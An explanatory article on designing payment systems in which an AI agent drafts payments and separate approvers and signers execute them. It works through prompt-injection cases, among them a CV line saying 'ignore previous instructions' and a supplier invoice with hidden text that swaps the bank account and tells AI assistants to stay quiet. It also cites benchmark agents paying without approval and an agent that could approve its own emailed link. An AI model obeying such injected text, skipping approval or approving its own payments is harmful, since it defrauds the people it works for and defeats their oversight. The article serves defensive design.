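# AI agents that draft payments and separate systems that approve them

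## An agent drafts a payment and something else signs it

An AI agent that drafts payments works out whom to pay, how much and into which account, then passes the draft to a separate system that decides whether the money moves. The agent can read the invoice, compare prices or fill in every field of a cryptocurrency transaction, but it does not have the key or credential that a bank, card network or blockchain requires to execute a payment. A person, or a set of fixed rules that a person wrote, approves or rejects the draft through an interface the agent cannot access, and another component signs approved payments. The same arrangement can be used for a household's card purchases, a company's supplier payments or a trader's cryptocurrency transactions. It is meant to keep an agent's errors, or an attacker's influence over the agent, from directly causing financial losses.

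### Agents, credentials and signatures

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes an AI agent as a system that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. An agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment (a "token") at a time by predicting what comes next. Ordinary software around the model turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or sending an order to a bank. An agent's power to pay therefore depends on which tools and credentials this software gives it, and has little to do with how capable the model is. Here, "authority" means the technical power to make a transaction happen, as distinct from the ability to suggest one.

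A payment credential is whatever a bank or card network accepts as proof that the account holder wants the payment. Some credentials are simply secrets. *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026), an essay by Ledger, which sells signing devices, describes card numbers on the early web as bearer tokens, meaning that anyone who had the number could spend the money. An online-banking password is not much safer, because anyone who learns it can try to use it, and an agent that has it can leak or misuse it.

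A signing key is a long secret number, *sk*, with a matching public key, *pk*, that anyone may know. To authorise a message *m*, such as "move 2 bitcoin from this address to that one", the holder of *sk* computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The device that stores *sk* can do this itself, so the key never has to leave it. Anyone with *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if σ fits both that key and that exact message. Changing one digit of the amount makes the check fail, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid signature without *sk*.

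A blockchain is a shared ledger kept by many computers, which check that every transfer they receive has a valid signature and enough funds behind it. A transfer that passes can go on the ledger. The check doesn't establish who or what triggered the signature, or whether the recipient is the one the payer had in mind. An agent can draft a thousand transactions without moving any money, because a transaction has no effect unless it is signed. This is why drafting and signing can be separated.

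How much a wrong payment costs depends a good deal on the payment method. US credit and debit cards come with legal protections and a process for disputing a purchase, according to *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, consumer advice from the US Federal Trade Commission. Cryptocurrency typically has neither, and the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. No central operator can reverse an entry in the ledger.

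Bank transfers fall in between, though for a business they can be closer to cryptocurrency. *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes how thieves wired $440,000 from a Missouri real-estate escrow company to Cyprus in March 2010. Attempts to recover the money failed, and the company sued its bank and lost. Under the applicable law, a bank generally bears the risk of a fraudulent order, but it can shift that risk to the customer if the two agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

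### Text that an agent takes for an instruction

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material an AI reads, and the AI follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's AI system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may act on that line because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it.

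In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, Schneier (2024) compares this to the old telephone network, where control signals travelled on the same line as callers' voices and a whistle could operate the switch. AT&T fixed that by moving the control signals to a separate channel. David C doubts that prompt injection will get an equivalent fix. Programmers closed a similar weakness in databases by keeping commands apart from the values users type in, but a language model makes no such distinction internally. He advises assuming that the model can be confused and constraining it with fixed, non-AI safeguards, because an attacker who confuses it could do anything the agent's tools allow, including emptying a bank account if the agent has the login.

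Researchers have already described the attack for bills and invoices. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for defending agents, describes an invoice whose hidden text makes an assistant replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. It adds that employees cannot guarantee that they will verify invoice details at scale. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for testing defences, a user asks an agent to pay a December bill that contains a request, disguised as a message from the user, for a transfer to a different account. A filter called PIGuard removes the request and reduces the success rate of this fixed wording to zero. But attackers can change their wording, and *AutoDojo* is designed to generate attacks that do so. David C likewise warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways.

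### The parts, in order

Five parts carry a payment from draft to execution.

1. The drafting agent is the AI system that prepares the transaction. It has no power to execute the transaction alone.
2. The proposal is the structured description that the agent submits for approval: payee, account or address, amount, currency, purpose. The structure matters because software can compare an account field with a record far more dependably than it can check a sentence. The Agent Payments Protocol is one attempt to standardise such descriptions.
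3. The approval surface is the interface, outside the agent's control, that shows the proposal and collects the decision on it. It might be a page in the firm's accounting system, the screen of a small hardware device or a bank's own prompt. Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions* reports on a product of the last kind, in which the customer sees the transaction and confirms it with a live selfie, even when the agent already has permission to access the account.
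4. The signer holds the signing key or payment credential and uses it once approval arrives. A hardware device may combine signer and approval surface in one case. In a company the signer may be a server that waits for, say, two approvals out of three.
5. The executing party is the bank, card network or blockchain that checks the signature or credential and moves the money.

The names describe roles, and a product may not fill the role it claims to. A pop-up drawn by the agent's own software is not an approval surface in this sense, however official it looks. A screen outside the agent's control can still mislead if an attacker compromises it some other way, as happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

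### One invoice, three designs

Suppose a small firm owes a supplier $4,800. The firm has paid this supplier many times, always to an account ending in 2207. An attacker who has got into the supplier's email sends the firm the real invoice with a new account number, ending in 9914. In white text on the invoice, invisible to a person, the attacker also claims that the supplier has verified the new account and that AI assistants need not mention the change. The firm's agent reads the invoice and drafts the payment.

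In the first design, the agent holds the firm's banking credential. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents in commerce, calls this kind of agent an autonomous financial agent, meaning one that has its own payment credentials and doesn't need human approval for each transaction. The agent reads the hidden line with the rest of the invoice, fills in the account ending in 9914 and sends the order. The bank finds that the credential is valid and pays. The attacker had to fool only the agent, and nobody at the firm has seen anything yet.

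The escrow case suggests that the bank would not notice a suspicious payment. The stolen $440,000 went out with the memo "invoice:equipment", although a real-estate escrow company has little use for equipment. The bank's employees saw the order only after it had cleared the password and device checks, and their job was to route it. The court accepted evidence that this was normal banking practice.

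In the second design, the agent first asks the bookkeeper in its chat window, "Pay $4,800 to your timber supplier for the March invoice?" The bookkeeper knows the supplier, was expecting the bill and types yes. The message is accurate, but it omits that the money will go to a different account from usual. Asking the agent about the account wouldn't be a reliable check, because the attacker has already compromised the agent.

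This design also fails to enforce the bookkeeper's confirmation, and better wording would not fix that. Mao and colleagues would class the agent as a co-pilot, their term for a tool that requires human confirmation, but the agent still holds the credential, and the bookkeeper's "yes" is only text in its conversation. An injected instruction could lead it to skip the question or treat an earlier "yes" as sufficient. The same failure may occur without an attacker. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that put models through 50 banking tasks in 1,600 attempts, recorded them executing payments without matching approval. (Its task environments are private, so outsiders cannot rerun it without access.) The chat question can still catch some honest mistakes. If the agent misreads $4,800 as $48,000 and reports the figure it plans to pay, the bookkeeper will probably object.

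In the third design the agent has no credential, so it can only submit a proposal with the payee, the amount and the account ending in 9914. The approval surface looks up the supplier in the firm's own records, which the agent cannot edit, and finds the account ending in 2207. It shows the bookkeeper both account numbers and a warning that they differ. She rings the supplier on the phone number she already has, learns that it hasn't changed banks, and rejects the proposal. The signer never receives an approval, so it doesn't sign the payment.

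The agent was just as compromised in this version as in the other two, but two changes saved the money. Removing the credential stopped the agent from paying on its own, and comparing the account with the supplier record made the mismatch visible to the bookkeeper. With only the first change, a separate screen would have shown her an account ending in 9914, and she might well have approved it unless she knew the supplier's number by heart. In the opinion piece *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais, the founder of a technology company, argues more generally that approval screens should take the critical details from the same structured description that the executing service will enforce, and that an agent's assurance that a transfer is safe cannot replace those details.

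The third design depends on some facts about the firm that are easy to get wrong. If the agent can also update supplier details, the hidden text can make it change the record before proposing the payment, so the two numbers will match. A new supplier may have no earlier number to compare. The signer must sign exactly the fields that the bookkeeper saw, and she must make the phone call using a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

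### Where the idea comes from

Accountants used a version of this separation long before computers. Double-entry bookkeeping posts each transaction to two separate books. *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, traces the practice to firms that had outgrown the owner's family and needed to control fraud by hired managers. When different clerks keep the books, most frauds require two people to collude. Banks apply the same idea to payments. Kayhan (2024), writing for Citi, describes a "maker" who creates a payment request and a "checker" who approves it.

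BancorpSouth had offered the escrow company this arrangement under the name "dual control". An order from one user would have waited in a separate queue until a second user, with a different login, approved it. The company signed a waiver instead. When the bank suggested dual control again in November 2009, four months before the theft, a manager replied that one employee was often alone in the office. An agent with broad access can undo such a control without anybody signing a waiver, because the same program can then both draft and approve a payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one AI access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can collapse decades of financial controls into a single identity.

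Cryptocurrency owners separated drafting from signing for a different reason: a stolen key usually meant that the money was gone. A hardware wallet is a small device that keeps the signing key away from the owner's computer. *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (2026), from Foundation, a company that makes such devices, describes the sequence. The phone or laptop prepares the transaction, and the device shows the destination, amount and fee on its own screen and signs only what the person approves. When an agent drafts the payment, it takes the laptop's place. Hardware wallets already treated the laptop as untrusted, so the design needs less change than one might think.

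A third precedent is 3-D Secure, which added a step to online card purchases to check that the person entering the card number was the cardholder and wanted to make that transaction. Ledger draws the comparison with agents and concedes that early versions of 3-D Secure were clumsy.

Ledger also promotes the slogan "agents propose, humans sign". A hackathon entry by Philippe, Guillaume and Rogers (2026) had used the wording by February 2026, and Rogers is a Ledger executive. Ledger's *Stay in control of your keys*, a page of its online shop, advertises the company's devices with a close variant. When Ledger launched its agent tools in July, The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) noted that some other firms' wallets already let agents act alone within rules the user has set.

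Ledger sells signing devices, so it has an obvious interest in seeing the slogan applied broadly, though none of this makes the slogan wrong. The company maintains that a smartphone or laptop, which may contain malware or poisoned documents, cannot securely sign an important transaction. BancorpSouth's dual control would not have met that standard, because it required only a second person with a second password.

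## Why two separate authorities are safer than one

The case for keeping a payment credential away from the agent that drafts the payment rests on five premises.

1. A bank, card network or blockchain executes a payment only when it receives a valid credential or signature.
2. The drafting agent cannot produce one.
3. An attacker who takes over the agent gains the agent's powers and no others, and so can submit proposals but cannot execute them.
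4. The approver, whether a person or a set of fixed rules, rejects most bad proposals.
5. The attack that defeated the agent has not also defeated the approval surface, the approver or the signer.

If all of this is true, stealing money through the agent requires a further failure elsewhere. Payment systems already enforce signature checks, engineers can keep a credential out of an agent's reach by ordinary means, and researchers can measure how often approvers catch bad payments. Showing that one attack won't defeat both the agent and the approver is much harder, and the possibility of such an attack accounts for most of the remaining risk in the worked example below.

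### Two keys, two people

Saltzer and Schroeder made the engineering version of this argument in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their design principles, separation of privilege, is to use a lock that needs two keys wherever feasible. Different programs, organisations or people can then hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

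The principle covers deception, including prompt injection, as well as theft. An attacker who fools the agent can use the agent's key but still lacks the other key.

Clark and Wilson reached a similar rule in 1987 by looking at how businesses prevent fraud. Under separation of duty, a company splits an operation into parts and has a different person perform each. In a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment. Their most basic rule is that anyone who may create or certify a transaction procedure may not also execute it. They accepted that collusion defeats the rule. An employee who wants to collude has to persuade a colleague, who might report the attempt, but an attacker who controls both the agent and the approval system doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

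In practice, companies have enforced separation of duty in looser forms. Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced separation of duty without satisfying Clark and Wilson's rules. They also gave an example of a "dynamic" policy. Under this kind of policy, two clerks may each draft and approve payments, but neither may approve a payment he or she drafted. A firm with several agents can apply the same policy only if each agent has its own login, because with a shared login the payment system has no record of which agent drafted each payment.

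### The confused deputy

Separation of duty concerns dishonest people, but an honest program can also do damage if it has more authority than the person giving it instructions. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

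One user gave the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no authority over the file and had not broken into anything.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own permission, and could not specify which one applied to which file. More checks would not have helped much, because blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped some legitimate uses. He preferred "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user would not have had.

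An agent with the firm's bank login is in the compiler's position. It takes the account number ending in 9914 from the invoice and the authority to pay from the firm, and combines them in one order. In NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. Hardy's fix needs a program that reliably uses each token for its own purpose, and a model that reads the firm's request and the invoice as one run of text isn't guaranteed to do this. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C advises reducing the risk and the impact, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Taking away the agent's credential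 reduces the impact because a confused agent can still write a bad proposal but has no authority to make the payment.

The signer can become a confused deputy too, because it holds authority while somebody else supplies the payee. If it signs anything that arrives in the right format, an attacker can use it much as Tymshare's user used the compiler. But the signer is easier to defend because it doesn't need to read invoices, emails or web pages. It can accept a few fields in a fixed format and reject everything else. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect line by line, a standard that a signer can meet, unlike a large language model.

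### One required signature or two

The slogan "agents propose, humans sign" fits two designs that give different protection.

In a single-signer design, the bank or blockchain requires only the signer's credential or signature and doesn't check whether an agent drafted the payment. An attacker who controls the agent still has to get a bad proposal approved, but an attacker who controls the signer can create and sign a new transaction without the agent or the approver. This design applies what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, the rule that each program should have only the powers its job requires, but one credential or signature is still enough to authorize a payment.

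Only a joint-signature design ensures that no single compromise is enough to make a payment. The party that executes the payment requires valid signatures from two or more separate parties, for example one from the agent's side and one from the approver's. Each side can then hold a key without being able to pay on its own.

| What the attacker controls | Agent holds the only credential | Single-signer design | Joint-signature design |
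|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | Can pay anyone | Needs approval of a bad proposal | Needs approval of a bad proposal |
| Signer only | No separate signer exists | Can pay anyone | Cannot pay |
| Agent and signer | No separate signer exists | Can pay anyone | Can pay anyone |

A second required signature protects against a hijacked signer. It adds no protection against a hijacked agent beyond what the approver already provides, so the top row is the same for both separated designs.

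Multi-signature is one of the two main ways cryptocurrency wallets implement joint signatures. The wallet's rules list *n* public keys and require valid signatures from at least *k* of them on the same transaction. A "two-of-three" wallet has three keys and needs signatures from any two. The network checks each signature separately, so it enforces the requirement itself.

Split-key signing, a form of multi-party computation (MPC), uses one public key and produces one ordinary signature, but nobody holds the whole private key. In the simplest version, two parties hold random numbers *x*₁ and *x*₂ that add up to the key *sk*. (All the sums here discard multiples of a fixed large number, as a clock discards multiples of twelve.) In a common type of signature called Schnorr, the final step is to compute

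*w* = *r* + *e* × *sk*

where *r* is a fresh random number and *e* is a number calculated from the transaction, the public key and a public counterpart of *r*. Because this is only addition and multiplication, the parties can divide the work. One computes *r*₁ + *e* × *x*₁, the other computes *r*₂ + *e* × *x*₂, and the sum of the two results is *w*. Neither party has to reveal its share. Real protocols add steps, partly to stop one party from choosing its random number after seeing the other's contribution.

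Banks can get a similar effect without the mathematics. Stealing one employee's login would not have been enough under the dual control that the escrow company turned down.

### Officers and key shares

Vendors use phrases such as "three of five" for both approval rules and signing arrangements, although the first counts people and the second counts key shares. Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026), in *ChainIT Transaction Truth*, give the example of an organization that requires two officers to approve a transfer while its split-key wallet uses a different threshold among servers. The officers may hold no key shares, and the server operators may have no legal authority to approve anything. Approval by enough officers establishes that the company has authorized the payment, while enough key shares produce a signature that the network will accept. Tacl and his co-authors, executives at the payments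 company ChainIT, require both, and they caution that not every component they describe is generally available.

A company can require several approvals for a payment and still rely on a single signer. In the enterprise product that Ledger describes, the signing key sits in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for storing keys. The company's policy may require two approvals out of three, or three out of five with one from the chief financial officer. The module signs once the policy is satisfied. An attacker who fully controlled the module, or could rewrite its policy, could get a signature without anyone's approval. That is a good reason to have people set the policy from secure hardware, and it may be why Ledger does so.

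The opposite mistake is to require several signers but have none of them check the transaction. Suppose five servers each hold a key share, any three can sign, and each adds its partial signature to whatever appears in a shared queue. An attacker who can write to the queue can get the three partial signatures without access to any key share. ChainIT's design is meant to prevent this by checking the transaction against the approved one before any server takes part in signing.

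Tacl and colleagues write that split-key security depends on the independence of the participants, as well as on the protocol, the protection of the shares and the recovery procedure. If five servers hold the shares but run in one cloud account under one administrator's login, anyone with that login can use the whole key.

### What the separation is worth

A small probability model can compare the designs. It covers some fixed period, say a year, and uses four quantities:

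- *a* is the chance that an attacker compromises the agent.
- *m* is the chance that the approver passes a bad proposal.
- *s* is the chance that an attacker compromises the signer.
- *c* is the chance of a shared cause, one fault or attack that defeats the drafting side and the approving side together.

Leave the shared cause out for a moment. A single-signer design loses money if a compromised agent gets a bad proposal approved, which has probability *am*, or if an attacker compromises the signer, which has probability *s*. Adding the two counts the cases where both happen twice, so the model subtracts *ams*. In a joint-signature design the attacker always needs the agent, and then needs either a mistaken approval or the signer as well. That gives *a*(*m* + *s* − *ms*). Putting the shared cause back in:

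Loss with a single signer = *c* + (1 − *c*)(*am* + *s* − *ams*)

Loss with joint signatures = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*(*m* + *s* − *ms*)

With invented values of *a* = 0.10, *m* = 0.05, *s* = 0.002 and *c* = 0.01, the single-signer design loses money with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00699, or about 1.7%. Joint signatures lower this to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00519, or about 1.5%. If the agent holds the credential, the probability is *a*, or 10% (10.9% with the shared cause included).

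Taking the credential away from the agent cuts the risk by a factor of about six. Requiring a second signature reduces it much less.

| Change to the invented values | Single signer | Joint signatures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69% | 1.51% |
| No shared cause (*c* = 0) | 0.70% | 0.52% |
| Shared cause half as likely (*c* = 0.005) | 1.20% | 1.02% |
| Approver never passes a bad proposal (*m* = 0) | 1.20% | 1.02% |
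| Weak signer (*s* = 0.03) | 4.45% | 1.78% |

The shared cause makes up about three-fifths of the single-signer total and two-thirds of the joint-signature total. With these numbers, halving it reduces risk as much as using an approver who never makes a mistake. The gain from joint signatures is exactly (1 − *c*)*s*(1 − *a*), which is tiny when the signer is hard to compromise but substantial when the signer is, say, an app on an ordinary phone.

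These results depend on assumptions that favor the separated designs. Apart from the shared cause, the model treats the three failures as independent, which is doubtful if the agent and the signer both belong to a small firm with one careless administrator. The model also allows only one bad proposal per compromise. If a hijacked agent submits ten and the approver judges each one independently, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the single-signer loss rises to roughly 5%. The model also counts thefts regardless of size and leaves out honest mistakes by the agent.

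### Programs that failed together

Engineers have met the independence problem before, in systems that use several copies of a part so that one can fail safely. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. The paper also reports tests run in 1984 to see whether software has the same weakness.

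Knight and Leveson examined N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the results decides the output. If versions fail independently, each with a small probability *p*, any two fail on the same input with probability *p*², which is far smaller. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from one specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial, which ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

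Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Knight and Leveson found the shared faults tended to be subtler than the others. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, as the specification required. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but comparing cosines gives wrong answers in borderline cases at the limited precision the task used. Programs from the two universities failed together, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the joint failures. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may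 simply be harder for everyone.

Because their result came from one fairly small program, Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

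Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Five agent systems, running various models, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. Those 48 produced 429 joint failures, where about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to use the circle passing through three points when the task needed the smallest circle enclosing them. Programs in different languages, from different companies' tools, often failed on the same inputs.

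Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times, but the figure 419 recurs throughout the results because whole clusters of programs shared the same errors. Voting removed errors made by only one program in a group, but not those made by most of the group. Similarly, in the payment model, better individual components reduce the loss towards *c* but not below it.

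For payments, the experiments probably understate the difficulty. Both drew their inputs at random, whereas a thief can keep looking for an invoice that gets past both the agent and the approver. A firm also can't easily measure its own *c*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. A payment system can tolerate more failures than an aircraft, but a firm would still need about 300 years without an incident to show with 95% confidence that its shared-cause risk is below 1% a year. In practice, it has to look for the shared causes and remove them.

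### What must differ between the two sides

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism is to minimise the mechanisms that different users share and depend on. Applying it to the drafting and approving sides gives a five-item checklist.

- They need different devices. If the agent runs on the bookkeeper's laptop and she approves payments in that laptop's browser, one piece of malware can alter both the draft and what she sees.
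- Different suppliers should provide the software. A supplier that ships a malicious update to the agent and the approval surface on the same morning has compromised both. A second supplier lowers this risk, though the coding-agent experiment suggests that changing the brand does not remove shared mistakes.
- The logins must be separate, and so must the ways of recovering them. Two strong passwords give little protection if anyone who can read one email inbox can reset both.
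- Different people should operate them. An administrator who can install tools for the agent and also edit the approval rules can do the whole job alone, and so can anyone who tricks or bribes that administrator.
- The approver needs facts from a source the agent cannot influence. In the timber invoice example, the saved supplier record and the phone number the bookkeeper already had provided this.

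The source of facts is the easiest of these to overlook, because a check can be worthless even when the hardware is completely separate. If the bookkeeper uses her own device, her own login and another company's software, but compares the proposal only with the invoice, the two will match because both contain the attacker's account number.

Having several signers doesn't protect against a failure in something they all share. Every signer in the 2025 Bybit theft used the same compromised signing interface, according to Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*. In the model's terms, that interface was a shared cause, so adding more people who used it would not have lowered *c*.

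Few organisations will separate all five completely. A two-person firm may not have different people to run the two sides, but it can block the agent's access to the supplier record within an afternoon, and separate logins cost very little. Where some sharing is unavoidable, it is better to set *c* to reflect it than to treat *a* times *m* as the risk.

### Delay, lost automation and lockout

Separate approval takes time. Reviewing 200 proposals a month at two minutes each takes a bookkeeper nearly seven hours, and a proposal that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday. The escrow company had this problem with dual control because one employee was often alone in the office. For large transfers, some delay can be deliberate. Trail of Bits suggests time locks, which hold funds for a set period so that people can respond to an attack.

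Approval also makes an agent less useful when speed matters. An agent that could buy something within a second of a price drop may have to wait an hour for a decision. Firms can recover the speed by letting fixed rules approve routine payments, but then nobody reviews those payments individually, and an attacker can study the rules.

Lockout is the more serious drawback, particularly in cryptocurrency, where no central operator can replace a lost key. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable because it adds parts that can fail. They also describe systems built to stop when two programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control system disconnected if its two programs differed by too much, which was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures. A Swedish railway system responded to disagreement by turning its signals red. A payment system should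 likewise refuse to pay when an approval is missing or the two sides disagree. Refusing is safe for a supplier invoice that can wait a day, but less safe for payroll.

Choosing a signing arrangement involves a trade-off between the risk of theft and the risk of lockout. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and a separate 1% chance of being lost, independently of the other keys.

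| Keys needed to pay | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two keys | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two keys instead of one makes theft a hundred times less likely but almost doubles the chance of losing access to the money. Adding a third key and requiring any two of the three triples the chance of theft, from a very low base, and makes lockout about 67 times less likely. That is usually a good trade, but the third key changes who can pay. If the agent holds one key, the bookkeeper's device holds another and the third is in a safe, the bookkeeper can pay without the agent by opening the safe. So can anyone who steals her device and opens the safe. If she instead keeps the third key in the same drawer as the device, a burglar who opens the drawer can take both and make payments.

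## What the drafting agent may hold and send

To draft a payment, an agent has to read the relevant records, submit a proposal and find out what happened to it. It can do all of this without the credential used to move the money. It may still need its own credential to identify itself to the approval service when it sends a proposal, but that credential should not allow anything else.

Ledger's Agent Intent, a service in which agents propose payments and a person reviews them, is built this way. Tessl's *wallet-cli-usage*, a published copy of Ledger's instruction file for agents, describes the commands in detail.

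### From enrolment to status

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and prints a link along with a fingerprint, a short code derived from the public key. The user checks that Ledger's approval page shows the same fingerprint and then admits the agent. The private key stays in the operating system's password store. It can sign proposals but not payments from the user's accounts.
2. The agent imports the list of accounts the user has let it see. It can then look up balances and read whatever invoices or web pages the task involves.
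3. It fills in the sending account, recipient, amount and asset, and can add a description. The software checks the fields, signs the proposal with the agent's key and submits it.
4. The proposal joins the user's queue, and the agent gets a review link to pass on. The user opens the link and either rejects the payment or approves it on a Ledger device.
5. The agent can look up the proposal's status at any time. The final states are success, failed, rejected, cancelled and expired.

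The queue lets an agent draft a payment overnight and the user decide in the morning whether to approve it. Ledger designed it for agents that run remotely, and notes on its developer site that an agent on the user's own laptop benefits much less from it.

An agent cannot edit a proposal. It has to cancel it before the user signs and submit a new one. For a currency swap, the agent proposes the two assets, the amounts and a provider, but the approval page fetches a fresh quote when the user opens it. This makes sense when prices change by the minute, though it means the user should rely on the figures on the approval page rather than those the agent reported earlier.

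### Fields that software can check

Here is how the agent's proposal for the timber invoice might look as separate fields, with the attacker's account number in it:

| Field | What the agent submits | What a program can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Timber supplier | The firm's supplier list |
| Account | Ending in 9914 | The supplier's saved account, ending in 2207 |
| Amount | 480000 | The purchase order |
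| Unit | US cents | The currency on the purchase order |
| Network | Domestic bank transfer | The networks the firm uses |
| Purpose | March invoice | Invoices the firm has already paid |
| Expiry | Friday, 5 p.m. | The clock |
| Agent's explanation | "The supplier has confirmed its new account" | Nothing |

Only the account fails its check, and the explanation is meant to excuse the failure. The comparison still produces a warning because the program doesn't use the explanation. A bookkeeper will read it, though, so the approval interface should label it as the agent's unverified claim and keep it separate from the checked fields. If the firm also uses an AI system to review proposals, the explanation could contain a second prompt injection aimed at that system.

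I would not drop the explanation altogether.

 

An honest agent can use it to tell the bookkeeper why a payment is unusual, which saves her a search.

Ledger's software applies several checks of this kind before it submits anything. Ethereum addresses can carry a checksum in their pattern of capital letters, so most typing errors make such an address invalid. If the agent names a token by its contract address, the token's official ticker must match the one in the amount, which stops an agent from passing off a worthless token as digital dollars. The software never rounds amounts, and it reports them in the smallest unit as text because many programs silently round very long numbers. Half an ether, for example, is 500,000,000,000,000,000 of these units.

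These checks catch mistakes better than they catch theft, because an attacker's address also has a valid checksum. The software leaves it to the person reviewing the proposal to check that the sender has enough money.

### What is on the market

Ledger's Wallet CLI, a program that an agent operates through typed commands, is already available, although Ledger labels it experimental. The user plugs a signing device into the computer where the agent is working and confirms each payment on the device when the agent requests it, since the CLI has no queue to hold payments for later approval.

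Agent Intent is newer. Ledger's shop page listed it as "coming soon", and Ledger (2026) announced it in a press release on 15 October. The developer site has instructions for enrolling an agent, with a warning that features may change. The press release also introduced the Atom, a phone-like device that goes on sale in summer 2027, according to The Paypers' *Ledger launches Atom secure phone after wallet tampering*. Agent Intent is meant to work best on the Atom but also works with compatible existing devices. In one of the developer site's examples, an agent finds a flight to Lisbon and drafts a Mastercard payment for it, but the commands in the instruction file cover only payments on Ethereum and Solana, and swaps on Ethereum.

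MoonPay (2026) released a similar product in March. Its agent looks for trades and prepares them, and the user signs each one on a Ledger device connected by USB. The company claims this leaves "no risk the agent will hallucinate and misuse the funds". That claim is too strong, because a user can still approve a payment to an address that the agent got wrong.

A much smaller tool, *request-wallet-sign*, had 44 downloads a week when the Ethereum website reviewed its listing in July 2026. The agent passes the transaction details to the tool, which opens a browser page that translates them into plain English. The user connects a wallet to the page and signs there, so the agent never holds the key. By default, the page comes from a server on the same computer as the agent. A hijacked agent with enough access to that computer could alter the summary, so the user should rely on what the wallet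 itself displays.

MetaMask's Agent Wallet differs from all of these because many payments never reach a person. It opened to early users on 8 June 2026, the date of The Block's *MetaMask debuts Agent Wallet giving AI bots self-custody access to Ethereum*. Evercode Lab, a software vendor, dates the general release to 6 August. The *Architecture* page of the wallet's documentation describes two setups.

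In the server setup, MetaMask keeps the key in a protected area of a server, where the agent can't reach it. When the agent requests a payment, the service can simulate it, scan it for signs of fraud and compare it with the user's rules. If the payment passes, it goes ahead; otherwise it waits for the user, who gets a phone notification or an emailed link, depending on how they signed in. Blockhead (2026) reports that the service declines the request if the user doesn't respond within five minutes. A user who misses the message may therefore miss a trade, but the money isn't sent.

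Emailing the approval link is risky for anyone whose agent also reads their mail. The agent could open the link and approve its own request, unless the page requires something the agent doesn't have.

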